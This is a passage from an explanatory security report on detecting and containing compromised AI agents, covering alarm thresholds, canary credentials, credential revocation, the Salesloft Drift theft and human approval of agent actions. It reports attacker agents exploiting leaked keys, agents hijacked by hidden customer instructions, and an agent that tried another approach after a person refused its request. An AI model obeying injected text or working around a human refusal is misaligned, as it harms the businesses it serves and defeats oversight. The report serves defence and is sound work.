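If a thief with a script can issue 20 refunds a minute, L rises to $60,000 and the threshold falls to about one in 300. Wang and colleagues suggest that wrongly halting legitimate work often costs more than occasionally missing a violation of a rule about the order of steps. In that case, C is larger than L and the threshold is above one half. C may be larger than L for a trading agent with open positions, but this is unlikely for refunds.

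The rule assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss if the alarm is true, and that waiting costs nothing if it is false. It also assumes that the shop has only those two options, chooses once, and cares only about the average cost. A company that one bad incident could bankrupt should act at a lower probability than the rule suggests.

The shop also has to estimate p. Its own history is a good start. If 3 of its last 30 alarms were genuine, p is about 10%, which is too low to justify stopping the agent. Microsoft recommends first running agent-blocking policies in report-only mode, where the system records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The shop could check those records to find out how often the policy would have been wrong.

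At 10%, the shop might still take a milder step. Suppose it lets the agent work but holds every refund for an employee's approval. If the alarm is false, the delay costs $50. If it is true, employees miss some bad refunds and the shop loses $200 instead of $1,000. The average cost is 50(1 − p) + 200p, and comparing this with the other two options gives:

| Chance that the alarm is true | Cheapest response |
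|---|---|
| Below 1 in 17 (about 6%) | Let the agent continue |
| Between 1 in 17 and 3 in 7 (about 43%) | Hold refunds for approval |
| Above 3 in 7 | Stop the agent |

Graded responses make economic sense because a partial measure with a low C is worth taking on weak evidence, while a measure with a high C needs stronger evidence. AgentCap's score includes neither L nor C, so whoever sets its thresholds has to account for them. A threshold that suits a payment agent could be far too strict for an agent that only reads delivery dates.

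### The bait that a legitimate agent took

Operators can get stronger evidence by planting a *canary credential*, a fake key that no legitimate program should use. Any use of it sets off an alarm. *Optional Traps*, the November 2026 laboratory study whose gateway stopped agents individually, examined how well this works when both attackers and legitimate users are language-model agents.

In a first exploratory run, the bait did not help. An attacking agent ignored the fake assets, found a real key that a debugging page had leaked, and exported the protected records in six requests. The study's author then closed the leak and ran a controlled test with a small model in 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions:

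| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Successful exports | Attackers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Nothing (page not found) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened with traps | A canary credential | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak was enough to prevent all the exports, so adding the traps did not prevent any more. The traps helped by identifying the attacker, which the gateway then blocked for 15 minutes. In the remaining session, the agent tried a key the system did not recognize and then ran out of turns without using the bait. With only 20 sessions per condition, seeing no successful exports is compatible with a true export rate of up to about 16%.

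The study also measured how quickly the gateway cut off an attacker on a cloud server. The attacker had a valid token, so only the alarm could stop it. After the attacker logged in to a decoy service, the gateway revoked its access 13 milliseconds after the decoy recorded the login and refused its next export 76 milliseconds later. The whole sequence took at most 303 milliseconds from the start of the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 requests. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds, and these two runs are the only measurements.

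In a later test with several agents, the gateway mistakenly revoked a legitimate agent's credentials after that agent found the bait key on the debugging page. In another run, a legitimate agent saw the bait key and left it alone. The usual argument for canary credentials, that only an intruder would touch them, is much weaker when a legitimate agent may pick up any key that looks useful.

The study recommends treating use of the bait as strong but inconclusive evidence, and responding with something narrow and reversible, such as the 15-minute block. The threshold rule supports this. Even if half of all such alarms were false, p would be 50%, well above the shop's threshold of one in six. The shop would have good reason to stop the agent at once, but not to retire it before someone had investigated.

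### Automatic action or a human decision

People disagree about whether software should cut off an agent without asking anyone. Supporters of automatic action argue that an agent can do a lot of damage while an administrator reads an alert. Valente and Zalewski want software to make all but a tiny percentage of containment decisions and send the rest to people. Microsoft warns that without an automatic policy, a compromised agent can keep its access indefinitely, even after the system has flagged it.

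The argument for having a person decide is that software makes mistakes and cannot always predict the consequences of stopping an agent. For human users flagged as risky, Microsoft offers an AI assistant that investigates and recommends a remedy but does not carry it out. Automatic responses also let an attacker shut down a healthy agent by faking an alarm. The gateway in *Optional Traps* rejected forged and repeated alarm messages, but the paper warns that a system that identifies clients by network address could block several innocent clients that share an address.

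The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners draws on both positions. It recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and systems that, when uncertain, stop and refer the matter to people. It also says agents should not take high-impact actions without human approval. That last rule arguably also applies to an AI component that decides whose access to cut off, as in Google's plan.

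Separating the temporary stop from the final decision resolves much of the disagreement. Someone has to investigate either way, so the question is whether the agent keeps working in the meantime. Suppose leaving a harmful agent running costs $1,000 an hour and stopping a harmless one costs $200 an hour. Stopping the agent then has the lower expected cost if the chance that it is harmful is above one in six, however long the investigation takes. A longer investigation makes a wrong initial choice more expensive, but it doesn't change that threshold.

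Software should therefore be able to impose stops that are easy to undo and affect only one agent, such as a hold on refunds. People should decide on anything that is hard to undo or affects other work. At the shop, canceling the database key would also break the nightly report, so an employee should approve it first unless there is clear evidence of theft. For a trading agent with open positions, even a brief automatic stop may be too dangerous, so the bank needs someone on duty who can decide quickly.

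The investigator also has to record the result correctly, because it affects later alarms. In Microsoft's system, an administrator who confirms a compromise raises the agent's risk level to high, which triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents. The administrator can instead clear the risk by dismissing it, which leaves similar activity open to future flags, or by marking the agent as safe, which instructs the system to avoid flagging similar activity. If the shop marks its agent as safe after a hurried look, but the agent was following a customer's hidden instructions, the next such attack may not raise an alarm.

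## Revoking credentials

Revoking one credential rarely ends an agent's access, because many credentials exist only to obtain others. An agent can use a refresh token to get new access tokens or a cloud account's key to start role sessions, and the program that started the agent can often get it a full new set of credentials. Whoever revokes access has to start with whatever issues the credentials and work down to the ones in use.

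### The order of the steps

If the shop suspects that someone has stolen its support agent's credentials, it should take these steps in order:

1. Block new credentials. The shop sets the authorization server to refuse every token request for the support agent. Until it does, the agent or a thief can replace a canceled token within seconds.
2. Revoke the refresh token. The block should already make it useless, but it lasts 30 days, and a thief's copy would work again if somebody lifted the block too early.
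3. End live access tokens and sessions. The agent's current access token has 45 minutes left, and neither of the earlier steps necessarily affects it.
4. Replace shared secrets. The database key takes longer to deal with because the nightly report needs a new one, and the shop loses money on refunds in the meantime.
5. Stop the agent's process. A thief with a copied token doesn't need the process, so stopping it first would leave the theft running. Many systems also restart a stopped process automatically and give it fresh credentials.
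6. Keep the logs. The shop saves the agent's record of its tool calls, the refund service's log and the authorization server's list of issued tokens. It has to copy anything that exists only in the process's memory or on a temporary machine before stopping the process.

A team that can do several of these at once should do so. The order also changes if the agent's machine is infected. On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two releases of Microsoft's official agent-building toolkit that contained a credential stealer. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. StepSecurity, one of the companies that detected it, advises isolating affected machines before running Python again, then rebuilding them from a clean base. The attacker could steal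 any new key that reaches an infected machine before it is rebuilt.

### Programs that can still issue credentials

An *orchestrator* is a program that creates agents, gives them tasks and often obtains their tokens. If an orchestrator runs the shop's support agent and an employee cancels the agent's access token at 10:00, the agent's next refund request fails. The orchestrator handles the failure as an ordinary fault and requests a new token, which the authorization server issues because the orchestrator's own credentials are still valid. Refunds resume by 10:01, while the employee's screen correctly shows the old token as revoked.

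This can happen without an attacker or any misbehavior by the orchestrator, since reliable software is supposed to retry. The authorization server should therefore enforce the block. The block also has to cover more than the support agent's name, or the orchestrator could create a replacement under a new name and obtain refund permissions for it.

Microsoft's identity system, Entra, has a similar arrangement. Companies create agents from a template called a *blueprint*, and Datadog Security Labs shows that anyone with a single secret from a blueprint can authenticate as the blueprint and as every agent identity associated with it. The secret in Datadog's example is valid for almost 15 months. If an administrator disables one agent, a thief with that secret can still sign in as the others.

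Entra also lets an agent have a separate user account, for systems that only accept users. A policy that blocks agent identities does not apply to these accounts, and vice versa, so the shop would need to block both.

The code in the toolkit attack copied stored passwords and keys. It also requested new tokens from cloud services, trying to exploit programs that can obtain them, although nobody has confirmed that it received any. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential", so replacing the stored secrets is an incomplete response. StepSecurity warned that tokens already issued also remain valid after the secrets are replaced. The attacker published the second malicious release after the package index had quarantined the first, because the quarantine removed the package but not the attacker's ability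 to publish.

A thief may also add a credential of their own. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion in which the attacker took over several user accounts and then tried to attach a new credential to an application's identity. The new credential would have let the attacker keep access after the company recovered the accounts. The attempt failed because the attacker lacked the necessary permissions, which shows how least privilege can make revocation easier. When the shop cancels the credentials it knows about, it should also look for any that nobody remembers creating.

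### API keys

An API key is the simplest credential to revoke. The service that issued it deletes it, and requests with that key start to fail. Deletion also breaks anything else that uses the key, which in the shop's case is the nightly report. The shop can avoid this by first creating a second key and moving the report to it, but a thief can keep using the old key in the meantime. That approach suits routine replacement, but if the shop knows that someone is copying customer records, it should delete the key right away and accept a missed report.

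Removing a key from program code does not revoke it. Git, the system most developers use to track changes to code, keeps every earlier version, so anyone with a copy of the repository can recover a deleted key. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a sponsored Help Net Security article from the security company GitGuardian, reports a test with ARTEX, an open-source program whose AI agents plan and carry out attacks. The researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key the researchers had removed in the change after they added it. The agent began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions did not mention credentials.

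GitGuardian also retested secrets that it had found on public GitHub and confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked in January 2026. The company sells tools for finding such secrets, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but this one is plausible because many keys have no expiry date and work until someone remembers to cancel them.

After replacing a key, the shop should check what anyone created with the old key while it was exposed. GitGuardian lists new keys, new accounts and new role assignments as the usual ways a thief keeps access. Deleting the original key would not remove any of them.

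### OAuth tokens

RFC 7009, published in 2013, is the internet standard for revoking OAuth tokens. A program sends the token to a dedicated address on the authorization server and proves its own identity. The server checks that it issued the token to that program, then cancels it. Under the standard, a server must support revoking refresh tokens and should support revoking access tokens. If it supports both, revoking a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant. Revoking an access token may leave the refresh token working.

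RFC 7009 works better for a program that is signing out than for a company responding to an emergency. The revocation request has to include the token and come from the program that received it, which in the shop's case is the agent under suspicion. An administrator would normally use the authorization server's own controls, which the standard does not cover. The server also returns the same success code for a token it has never seen, so that code does not prove that the request revoked the right token.

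RFC 7009 also does not specify how the refund service should detect that a token has been revoked. One method is *introspection*, which RFC 7662 standardized in 2015. When a request arrives, the refund service sends the token to the authorization server, which returns whether the token is active and may include its scopes and expiry time. Once the shop has revoked the token, the server reports it as inactive and the refund fails.

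The standard allows services to cache the results of token checks to save time. A refund service that caches them for five minutes may accept a token for up to five minutes after it is revoked. Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of cached checks applies here, and the shop has little reason to cache them for refunds.

Many services accept *self-contained* tokens without contacting the authorization server. These tokens contain their permissions and expiry time, along with the authorization server's digital signature. The refund service checks the signature with a public key it already has, then checks the expiry time. This is fast and works even when the authorization server is down. But revoking a token changes nothing inside it, so the refund service keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires.

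There are two ways to shorten the wait. The shop can give the refund service a list of canceled tokens to check before it accepts a request, which works only if the service supports such a list. Or the authorization server can replace the key that it signs with. Once the services stop accepting the old key, every token signed with it fails, including those of properly working programs. Replacing the key is too drastic for one misbehaving agent, but it is necessary if someone has stolen the signing key.

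### Cloud sessions

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has no button that deletes the temporary credentials of a role session. It does check the role's permissions on every request, so an administrator can add a rule that overrides all the others:

deny every action if *t*(issued) < *t*(cutoff).

An AWS role session can last up to 12 hours, so waiting for it to expire is rarely an option. The AWS console can automatically add a rule that blocks sessions started before a cutoff time and leaves later ones unaffected. According to AWS's documentation, the console sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that begin while the rule is still spreading through Amazon's systems.

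The rule affects every program that uses the role. Legitimate programs regain access by opening a new session, which starts after the cutoff, but a thief who can still take on the role can do the same. The administrator therefore has to change who may take on the role before adding the rule.

Google's cloud gives programs identities called service accounts. According to Google's documentation, deleting a service account's key does not cancel short-lived tokens already obtained with it. To cancel those, an administrator has to disable or delete the service account, which stops everything that runs under it. Access changes in Google's cloud usually take effect in about two minutes but can take seven or more.

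In Entra, an access token lasts between 60 and 90 minutes by default. Disabling an agent stops it from acquiring new tokens, but it can still use its existing tokens to reach the company's resources until they expire or the service is notified of the change. Microsoft's statement that a disabled agent cannot reach those resources is true only after that. Entra's continuous access evaluation feature notifies services within about 15 minutes, but not every service or type of identity supports it.

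Cloud companies sometimes revise these figures, and a company's own settings can change them too. The shop should measure the delay by revoking a test agent's access and timing how long its requests continue to succeed.

### Certificates

A certificate authority revokes a certificate by publishing its serial number in a *revocation list*, because it cannot delete the certificate from the machine that holds it. The list is a signed file that also gives the date of the next edition. Services download the list and usually keep it until that date. If the authority publishes once a day, a service may accept a canceled certificate for most of a day.

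A service can also use a protocol called OCSP to ask the authority whether a single certificate has been revoked. If no answer comes, many programs accept the certificate, so that they don't fail whenever the authority is unreachable. A thief who can block the request can therefore keep using a revoked certificate.

Short certificate lifetimes avoid much of this. SPIRE, the main software for running SPIFFE, issues certificates for one hour by default, and the shop could refuse to renew one. Services would not need a list of revoked certificates, and the delay could not exceed an hour. With either method, the shop also has to close open connections. A service normally checks a certificate only when a connection begins, so an agent that connected at 9:00 may keep working through that connection long after its certificate has expired.

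### Calculating the exposure window

Up to now the exposure window has started at the decision to withdraw access, which is the right starting point for comparing credentials. The damage starts earlier, with the first misuse. Measured from there, the full exposure window is

E = D + Q + H,

where D is the delay before anyone detects the misuse, Q is the delay before someone decides to revoke, and H is the time for which services still honor the credential afterwards.

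Suppose the shop reacts the moment its alarm goes off. It blocks new tokens and revokes the refresh token, but the refund service checks access tokens locally, so it will accept the current token until it expires. That token has 45 minutes left, so H is 45 minutes. At 20 refunds an hour, the agent can issue 15 more refunds, worth $750, not counting refunds already in the queue, which may go out whatever happens to the token. A thief whose script issues 20 refunds a minute could issue 900 in the same time, worth $45,000.

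The table shows what happens if the shop takes longer to decide, assuming the agent works at its usual pace and renews its token only when the old one expires.

| Time from alarm to revocation | Refund service checks the token locally | Refund service asks the issuer each time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 refunds ($750) | None |
| 15 minutes | 15 refunds ($750) | 5 refunds ($250) |
| 30 minutes | 15 refunds ($750) | 10 refunds ($500) |
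| 60 minutes | 35 refunds ($1,750) | 20 refunds ($1,000) |

When tokens are checked locally, waiting half an hour to revoke the agent's credentials does not prolong its access, because its current token would have worked until it expired anyway. A 45-minute delay gives the agent much more time, because by then it has obtained a new token that lasts another hour. If the shop is unsure what to do, it should at least block renewal before the current token expires, since the block is easy to lift after a false alarm.

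The detection delay adds to the losses in every row. If the bad refunds began half an hour before the alarm, the shop has lost another $500 on 10 refunds, whichever token it chose. In real thefts, detection is often the longest part of the window.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is a chat product from Salesloft that businesses connect to their customer records at Salesforce. RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments* describes it as an AI chat agent. In 2025, attackers stole the OAuth tokens for these connections and used them to copy data from many businesses. The attackers used the tokens directly with their own program, so the theft did not result from an error by Drift's AI. A Google analyst estimated that over 700 organizations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist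 via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

Most of the dates below come from Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The earliest entry comes from the law firm McDermott's summary, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers have access to Salesloft's development platform |
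| August 8 | The first known theft of Salesforce data |
| August 9 | The attackers read email in a few Google Workspace accounts with tokens from another product, Drift Email |
| August 18 | The last known theft of Salesforce data |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of the Drift application's active access and refresh tokens |
| August 28 | Google confirms the theft of the Drift Email tokens, having revoked them and disabled the connection |

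The mass revocation came twelve days after the first known theft. Google's account does not show when anyone first noticed the thefts, so it is unclear how much of that time went to detecting them and how much to deciding what to do. A faster way to revoke tokens would have made little difference, because the known thefts had ended two days before the mass revocation.

The August 20 revocation evidently did not cover every connection. Larsen and colleagues do not say so outright, but Google would not have needed to revoke the Drift Email tokens later if Salesloft and Salesforce had already revoked them. Salesloft had initially suggested that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. The only email access that Google reports took place on August 9, so there is no sign that the thieves used the extra eight days, though they could have. Google later advised customers to treat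 every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised, which would have been the safer assumption from the start.

The thieves also searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Businesses had left these in Salesforce records such as support cases, and canceling the Drift tokens did not revoke those secrets. When the shop replaces shared secrets, it has to include any that the agent could read, even if the agent never had permission to use them. For example, a customer may have pasted a password into a message to the support agent.

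TechNadu's *Salesloft Breach Exploits OAuth Tokens for Salesforce Data Theft Campaign* reports that mass revocation also forced customers to reconnect Drift to their systems. Presumably this included some customers whose data had not been taken. Salesloft had little alternative, because so many tokens were in doubt. The attackers had deleted their query jobs at Salesforce but had not affected the logs, so customers could at least investigate.

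### Five minutes from search to theft

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Their agents then signed in as those applications and acted inside the companies that owned them. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reported that one agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub to taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's storage service for keys and passwords.

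The five minutes began with the search, and the secret may have been public for years by then, so the case does not show how soon after a leak an attack will come. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this was a single observed case, not an average. Reports also differ on the software involved. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general without naming ARTEX.

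The published times for other attacks are longer. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that one group went from choosing its targets to privileged access in less than three hours. Google described a case with similar tools in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. In the five-minute case, some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of Key Vault's interface, but the agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later. A defender cannot count on such mistakes to delay an attack for long.

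A company that has to notice an alert, find the key's owner and hold a discussion will not revoke the key within five minutes. But it doesn't need to investigate or discuss a key that appears in public code, because that key is compromised whether or not anyone has used it yet. GitHub automatically scans public repositories for secrets and raises an alert when it finds one. The company can have that alert trigger revocation automatically, provided it already knows which programs will fail and has decided to accept those failures.

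A company can also avoid having a secret to leak. Microsoft recommends managed identities, which let a program in its cloud obtain tokens without a stored password or key, so code in a public repository contains nothing a thief could sign in with. However, the credential-stealing malware in Microsoft's agent toolkit also requested managed-identity tokens, so a company that uses managed identities still needs a way to stop the tokens from being issued.

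## Raising the authentication level

If the shop only suspects that someone has stolen its support agent's token, it can leave the token valid and require better proof of who is sending the requests. Websites often do this with people, for example when a bank asks for a code from the customer's phone before a large transfer. It is less obvious what would count as better proof from an agent.

### Levels for people

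NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set three authentication assurance levels for people who use US government systems online. The levels depend on *factors*, which are kinds of proof: something a person knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). *Authentication Assurance Levels*, the chapter with the detailed requirements, also limits how long a login lasts.

| Level | What the person must prove | When the person must log in again |
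|---|---|---|
| 1 | One factor, such as a password | After 30 days |
| 2 | Two different factors, such as a password and a one-time code from a device | After 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity |
| 3 | Two different factors, including a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device | After 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity |

A second factor helps because an attacker usually has to steal it in a different way. Someone in another country who guesses a password doesn't also get the phone. An agent has no fingerprint or phone, and if the shop gives it a second secret, the agent will probably store it next to the first. An attacker who can read one can then read both, so the two secrets count as a single factor.

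Level 3 also requires *authentication intent*, a deliberate act such as touching a security key. This makes it harder for malware to log in without the person noticing. A program that answers every request automatically can't show that anyone intended to log in. A machine can meet the level 3 requirements that concern the key, such as keeping it in protected hardware and preventing an attacker from recording a login and replaying it.

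NIST allows services to require extra checks when they see signs of fraud, such as an unexpected location, but those signs never count as an authentication factor. By the same reasoning, a month of normal behavior does not prove an agent's identity.

Raising an agent's authentication level can mean making the person behind it log in again, requiring a stronger credential from the machine, or having a person approve each sensitive action. Only the approval step requires someone to look at the action itself, such as a refund.

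### Making the person log in again

Many agents work with tokens that a person obtained for them. Suppose the support agent's owner logged in nine days ago and authorized its access. The agent has used its refresh token to get a new access token every hour since, so its access token is at most an hour old even though the login is nine days old.

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, define a standard way for a service to ask for a newer or stronger login. The standard is also known as RFC 9470. For a $50 refund, it would work like this:

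1. The agent sends the refund request with its access token.
2. The refund service looks up when and how the owner logged in, either in the token or by asking the authorization server. Renewing a token does not change this information. The service refuses the request and states what it requires, such as a login with a security key in the last five minutes.
3. The agent's software sends the owner's browser to the authorization server with those requirements.
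4. The owner logs in, and the server issues a new access token that records the new login.
5. The agent repeats the request with the new token.
6. The refund service checks the login details and issues the refund.

If the owner can't meet the requirements, the authorization server should return an error. If it issued another inadequate token instead, the agent could keep trying and failing.

If the refund service checks tokens locally, this exchange can stop a stolen token faster than revocation does. The service can start requiring a recent login as soon as the alarm goes off, so the token fails on its next request instead of working until it expires. The shop has to build this check in advance, and every program that uses the service has to be able to respond to it.

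Bertocci and Campbell call "authentication level" a metaphor, because the standard doesn't rank login methods. Each service decides which ones it accepts. They add that a program may do better to keep its old token for routine requests and use the new one only where necessary. The support agent could then look up orders without interrupting its owner.

The new login proves that the owner was present, but not that the owner saw the refund that prompted it. The new token also works for other refunds until the login is too old. If an attacker's text has taken over the agent, an owner who logs in when prompted gives the agent a token it can use for the attacker's refunds. Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious service could abuse its ability to trigger login prompts.

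The exchange also needs a person at a browser, and an agent working overnight on a server doesn't have one. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative called CIBA. The software contacts the authorization server directly and tells it whom to ask. The server sends a prompt to that person's phone, and the software receives a new token if the person approves or an error if they refuse.

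CIBA was not designed for agents. Its examples include a bank teller checking a customer's identity and a shopper paying at a till. The shopper can compare a short code on the till with the one on their phone, but the owner of an agent on a remote server has no second screen to check. The phone can also display a message, which should be short according to the specification. The program requesting approval writes that message, so a hijacked agent that sends its own request could describe a $500 refund as a routine login. The refund service, or another program outside the agent, should therefore send the request.

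CIBA can also require a secret code from the person before the server sends a prompt, which prevents strangers from flooding the person's phone with prompts. That protection disappears if the agent stores the code so that it can request a prompt at any time.

An agent that works under its own identity has nobody behind it who could log in again. Even when there is a person, they can't log in constantly. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) calls it "untenable" to authenticate again for every small change in permissions, and gives the example of a disaster-response agent that finds a survivor and has to alert other agents that send medical help and supplies. Microsoft warns about agents that accept messages without any sign-in, because anyone who finds the agent's address can use the access it already has.

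### Stronger credentials for the machine

An ordinary access token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who holds it. A *key-bound token* also requires a private key, which the agent uses for signing but never sends.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) standardizes one version. The agent creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the agent sends a new proof signed with the private key. The proof covers the service's address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and the token. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce this proof, so the refund service refuses the thief's request.

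*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) ties the token to the agent's certificate instead. The agent proves that it holds the certificate's private key when it opens an encrypted connection, and the service rejects the token if it is tied to a different certificate. The service has to ask for the certificate before it sees any token, so the shop can't apply this check only to tokens that look suspicious. The shop has to require certificates from everyone who connects to that address.

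Either method fails if the private key is in a file next to the token, because malware can copy both. Security hardware, such as the TPM chip in many computers, can sign with a key without releasing it. But Fett and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who runs code inside the program can get new proofs signed while the program is online. The attacker can also prepare proofs with future dates and use them elsewhere later, unless the service requires each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service recently issued.

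The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the refund amount. Encryption protects the amount in transit to the refund service, but neither encryption nor the proof helps if the agent enters the wrong amount.

After the alarm, the shop could move to key-bound tokens by having the refund service refuse all bearer tokens. It should revoke the refresh token first, because a thief who has copied both that token and the credentials the agent uses to identify itself to the authorization server could otherwise get a new access token bound to the thief's own key.

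In *attestation*, the machine's hardware signs a statement of what software is running, and a verifier compares it with an approved version. If an attacker has changed the agent's program, the system can withhold the key. However, an agent hijacked by a hostile message from a customer can still pass, because the message doesn't change the program's files.

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, a design by an independent researcher, combines these measures. A separate program keeps the agent's keys in hardware and signs its requests. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't be tricked into getting a login signed for an attacker's website. Services can set requirements using four levels:

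- **AL0:** the key is in software.
- **AL1:** the key is in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud identity.
- **AL2:** the key is in dedicated security hardware, but nothing isolates the other software on the machine.
- **AL3:** the hardware also isolates the agent's code and attests to the software that runs it.

Ganesan's levels resemble NIST's, but they describe how well a machine protects a key, while NIST's describe how reliably a service can confirm that it is dealing with a particular person. Requiring AL3 at the refund service would not show whether a refund is justified.

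The design also numbers each login. If a service receives a number no higher than the last one, it treats the credential as cloned and revokes it. This could reveal an unnoticed theft, but two genuine logins that arrive out of order would also trigger a revocation.

Ganesan has not built the full system, so there are no measurements of how well it works. On most desktop computers, the system would rely on a software check to decide which programs may request a signature, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check. Ganesan also accepts that hostile text can still make an agent misuse the services it is allowed to use.

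Few of the tools that agents use support these measures. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect agents to tools and data. Of these servers, 53% relied on static keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. The shop's database key is also static, so there is no login to renew or private key to check. The shop can only replace the static key or put an intermediary in front of the database.

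### Having a person approve each action

Approval is different because an employee judges the refund itself. In Ganesan's design, the approver sees a summary of one action on their phone and signs it with a *passkey*, a private key that people can use instead of a password. The signature covers only that action, so nobody can reuse it for another refund.

An employee can only make a good decision if the approval prompt contains the right information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context. Others show the raw command, which is useful to a programmer but probably not to someone on a support desk. Even programmers can miss the risk in a command that looks routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. Approving it allows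 whatever code the script contains.

A prompt can also describe one action accurately and still hide a problem, because an action that is acceptable by itself can complete something the user has forbidden (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). Suppose the support agent asks three times to refund $50 on the same $50 order. Each request looks fine, but together they would return $150. The paper recommends restating what the user wanted, tying the review to the exact action, showing the combined consequence and making every claim checkable. The shop's employee would need to see the complaint, the price of the order and any earlier refunds, all from the shop's own records, because the agent's summary could contain the error the employee is supposed to catch.

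*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether an action can be undone. At the shop, this would help employees spend more time on a payment to an unfamiliar account than on a draft email.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. Some reports involved both problems. The study covers only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often approval works.

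In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved about 40% (96 of 238) of the prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Among the first 94 participants, permission rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop condition did. The 40% figure comes from an exploratory analysis, and a trained employee who knows the shop's orders may do better, but it is a poor result for a control that depends on people refusing.

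It would also change the shop's decision after an alarm. The earlier calculation assumed that employees who had to approve every refund would miss 20% of the bad ones, reducing the loss from $1,000 to $200. If they missed 40%, the loss would be $400. Holding refunds for approval would then be the cheapest response when the chance of a real problem was between about 8% and 27%, compared with 6% to 43% before. Above 27%, the shop should stop the agent.

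Attention can also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. They may have learned that the code was good, had too much work, or stopped looking carefully out of habit. The paper favors habit on the grounds that approvals rose as comments fell, whereas reviewers who had only gained trust would have kept inspecting as closely. That argument is not conclusive, since it can be sensible to check a reliable colleague less. The cause matters less for security than the decline itself, because reviewers who have become less attentive over months of good work are less likely to notice if someone hijacks the agent.

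A company can test whether its reviewers check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting clearly wrong proposals that are blocked from taking effect. The shop could insert a refund for an order that never existed and see who approves it. At 20 refunds an hour, one employee with no other work has three minutes for each. If most approvals take two seconds, the employee isn't checking the orders.

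Asking for approval less often should help. The shop could require it only for refunds above $100 or for a second refund on the same order, but a manipulated agent could stay just below the limit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes systems that assess the risk of each action and ask only about the dangerous ones. These are supposed to reduce interruptions without weakening security, but the paper found none in production use as of May 2026.

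A refusal also has to stop the agent from seeking the same result another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then saw the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. If an employee rejects a refund, the refund service should block any other request for that order, including one for store credit. Requests already under way need separate treatment, because some approval gates let parallel actions through.

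### Three faults in the refund agent

The shop's alarm could have at least three causes. A thief may be using a copy of the agent's token. A customer may have hidden an instruction in a message to refund an order that arrived intact. Or the agent may have confused two customers and refunded the wrong one.

| Fault | New login by the owner | Key-bound token | Approval of each refund |
|---|---|---|---|
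| Copied token | Stops the thief, unless the owner completes a login that the thief requested | Stops the thief, unless the thief can also use the agent's key | Stops the refund if the employee sees that no customer complained |
| Malicious instruction | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops the refund if the employee checks the complaint against the order |
| Plain mistake | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Stops the refund if the employee notices the wrong customer |

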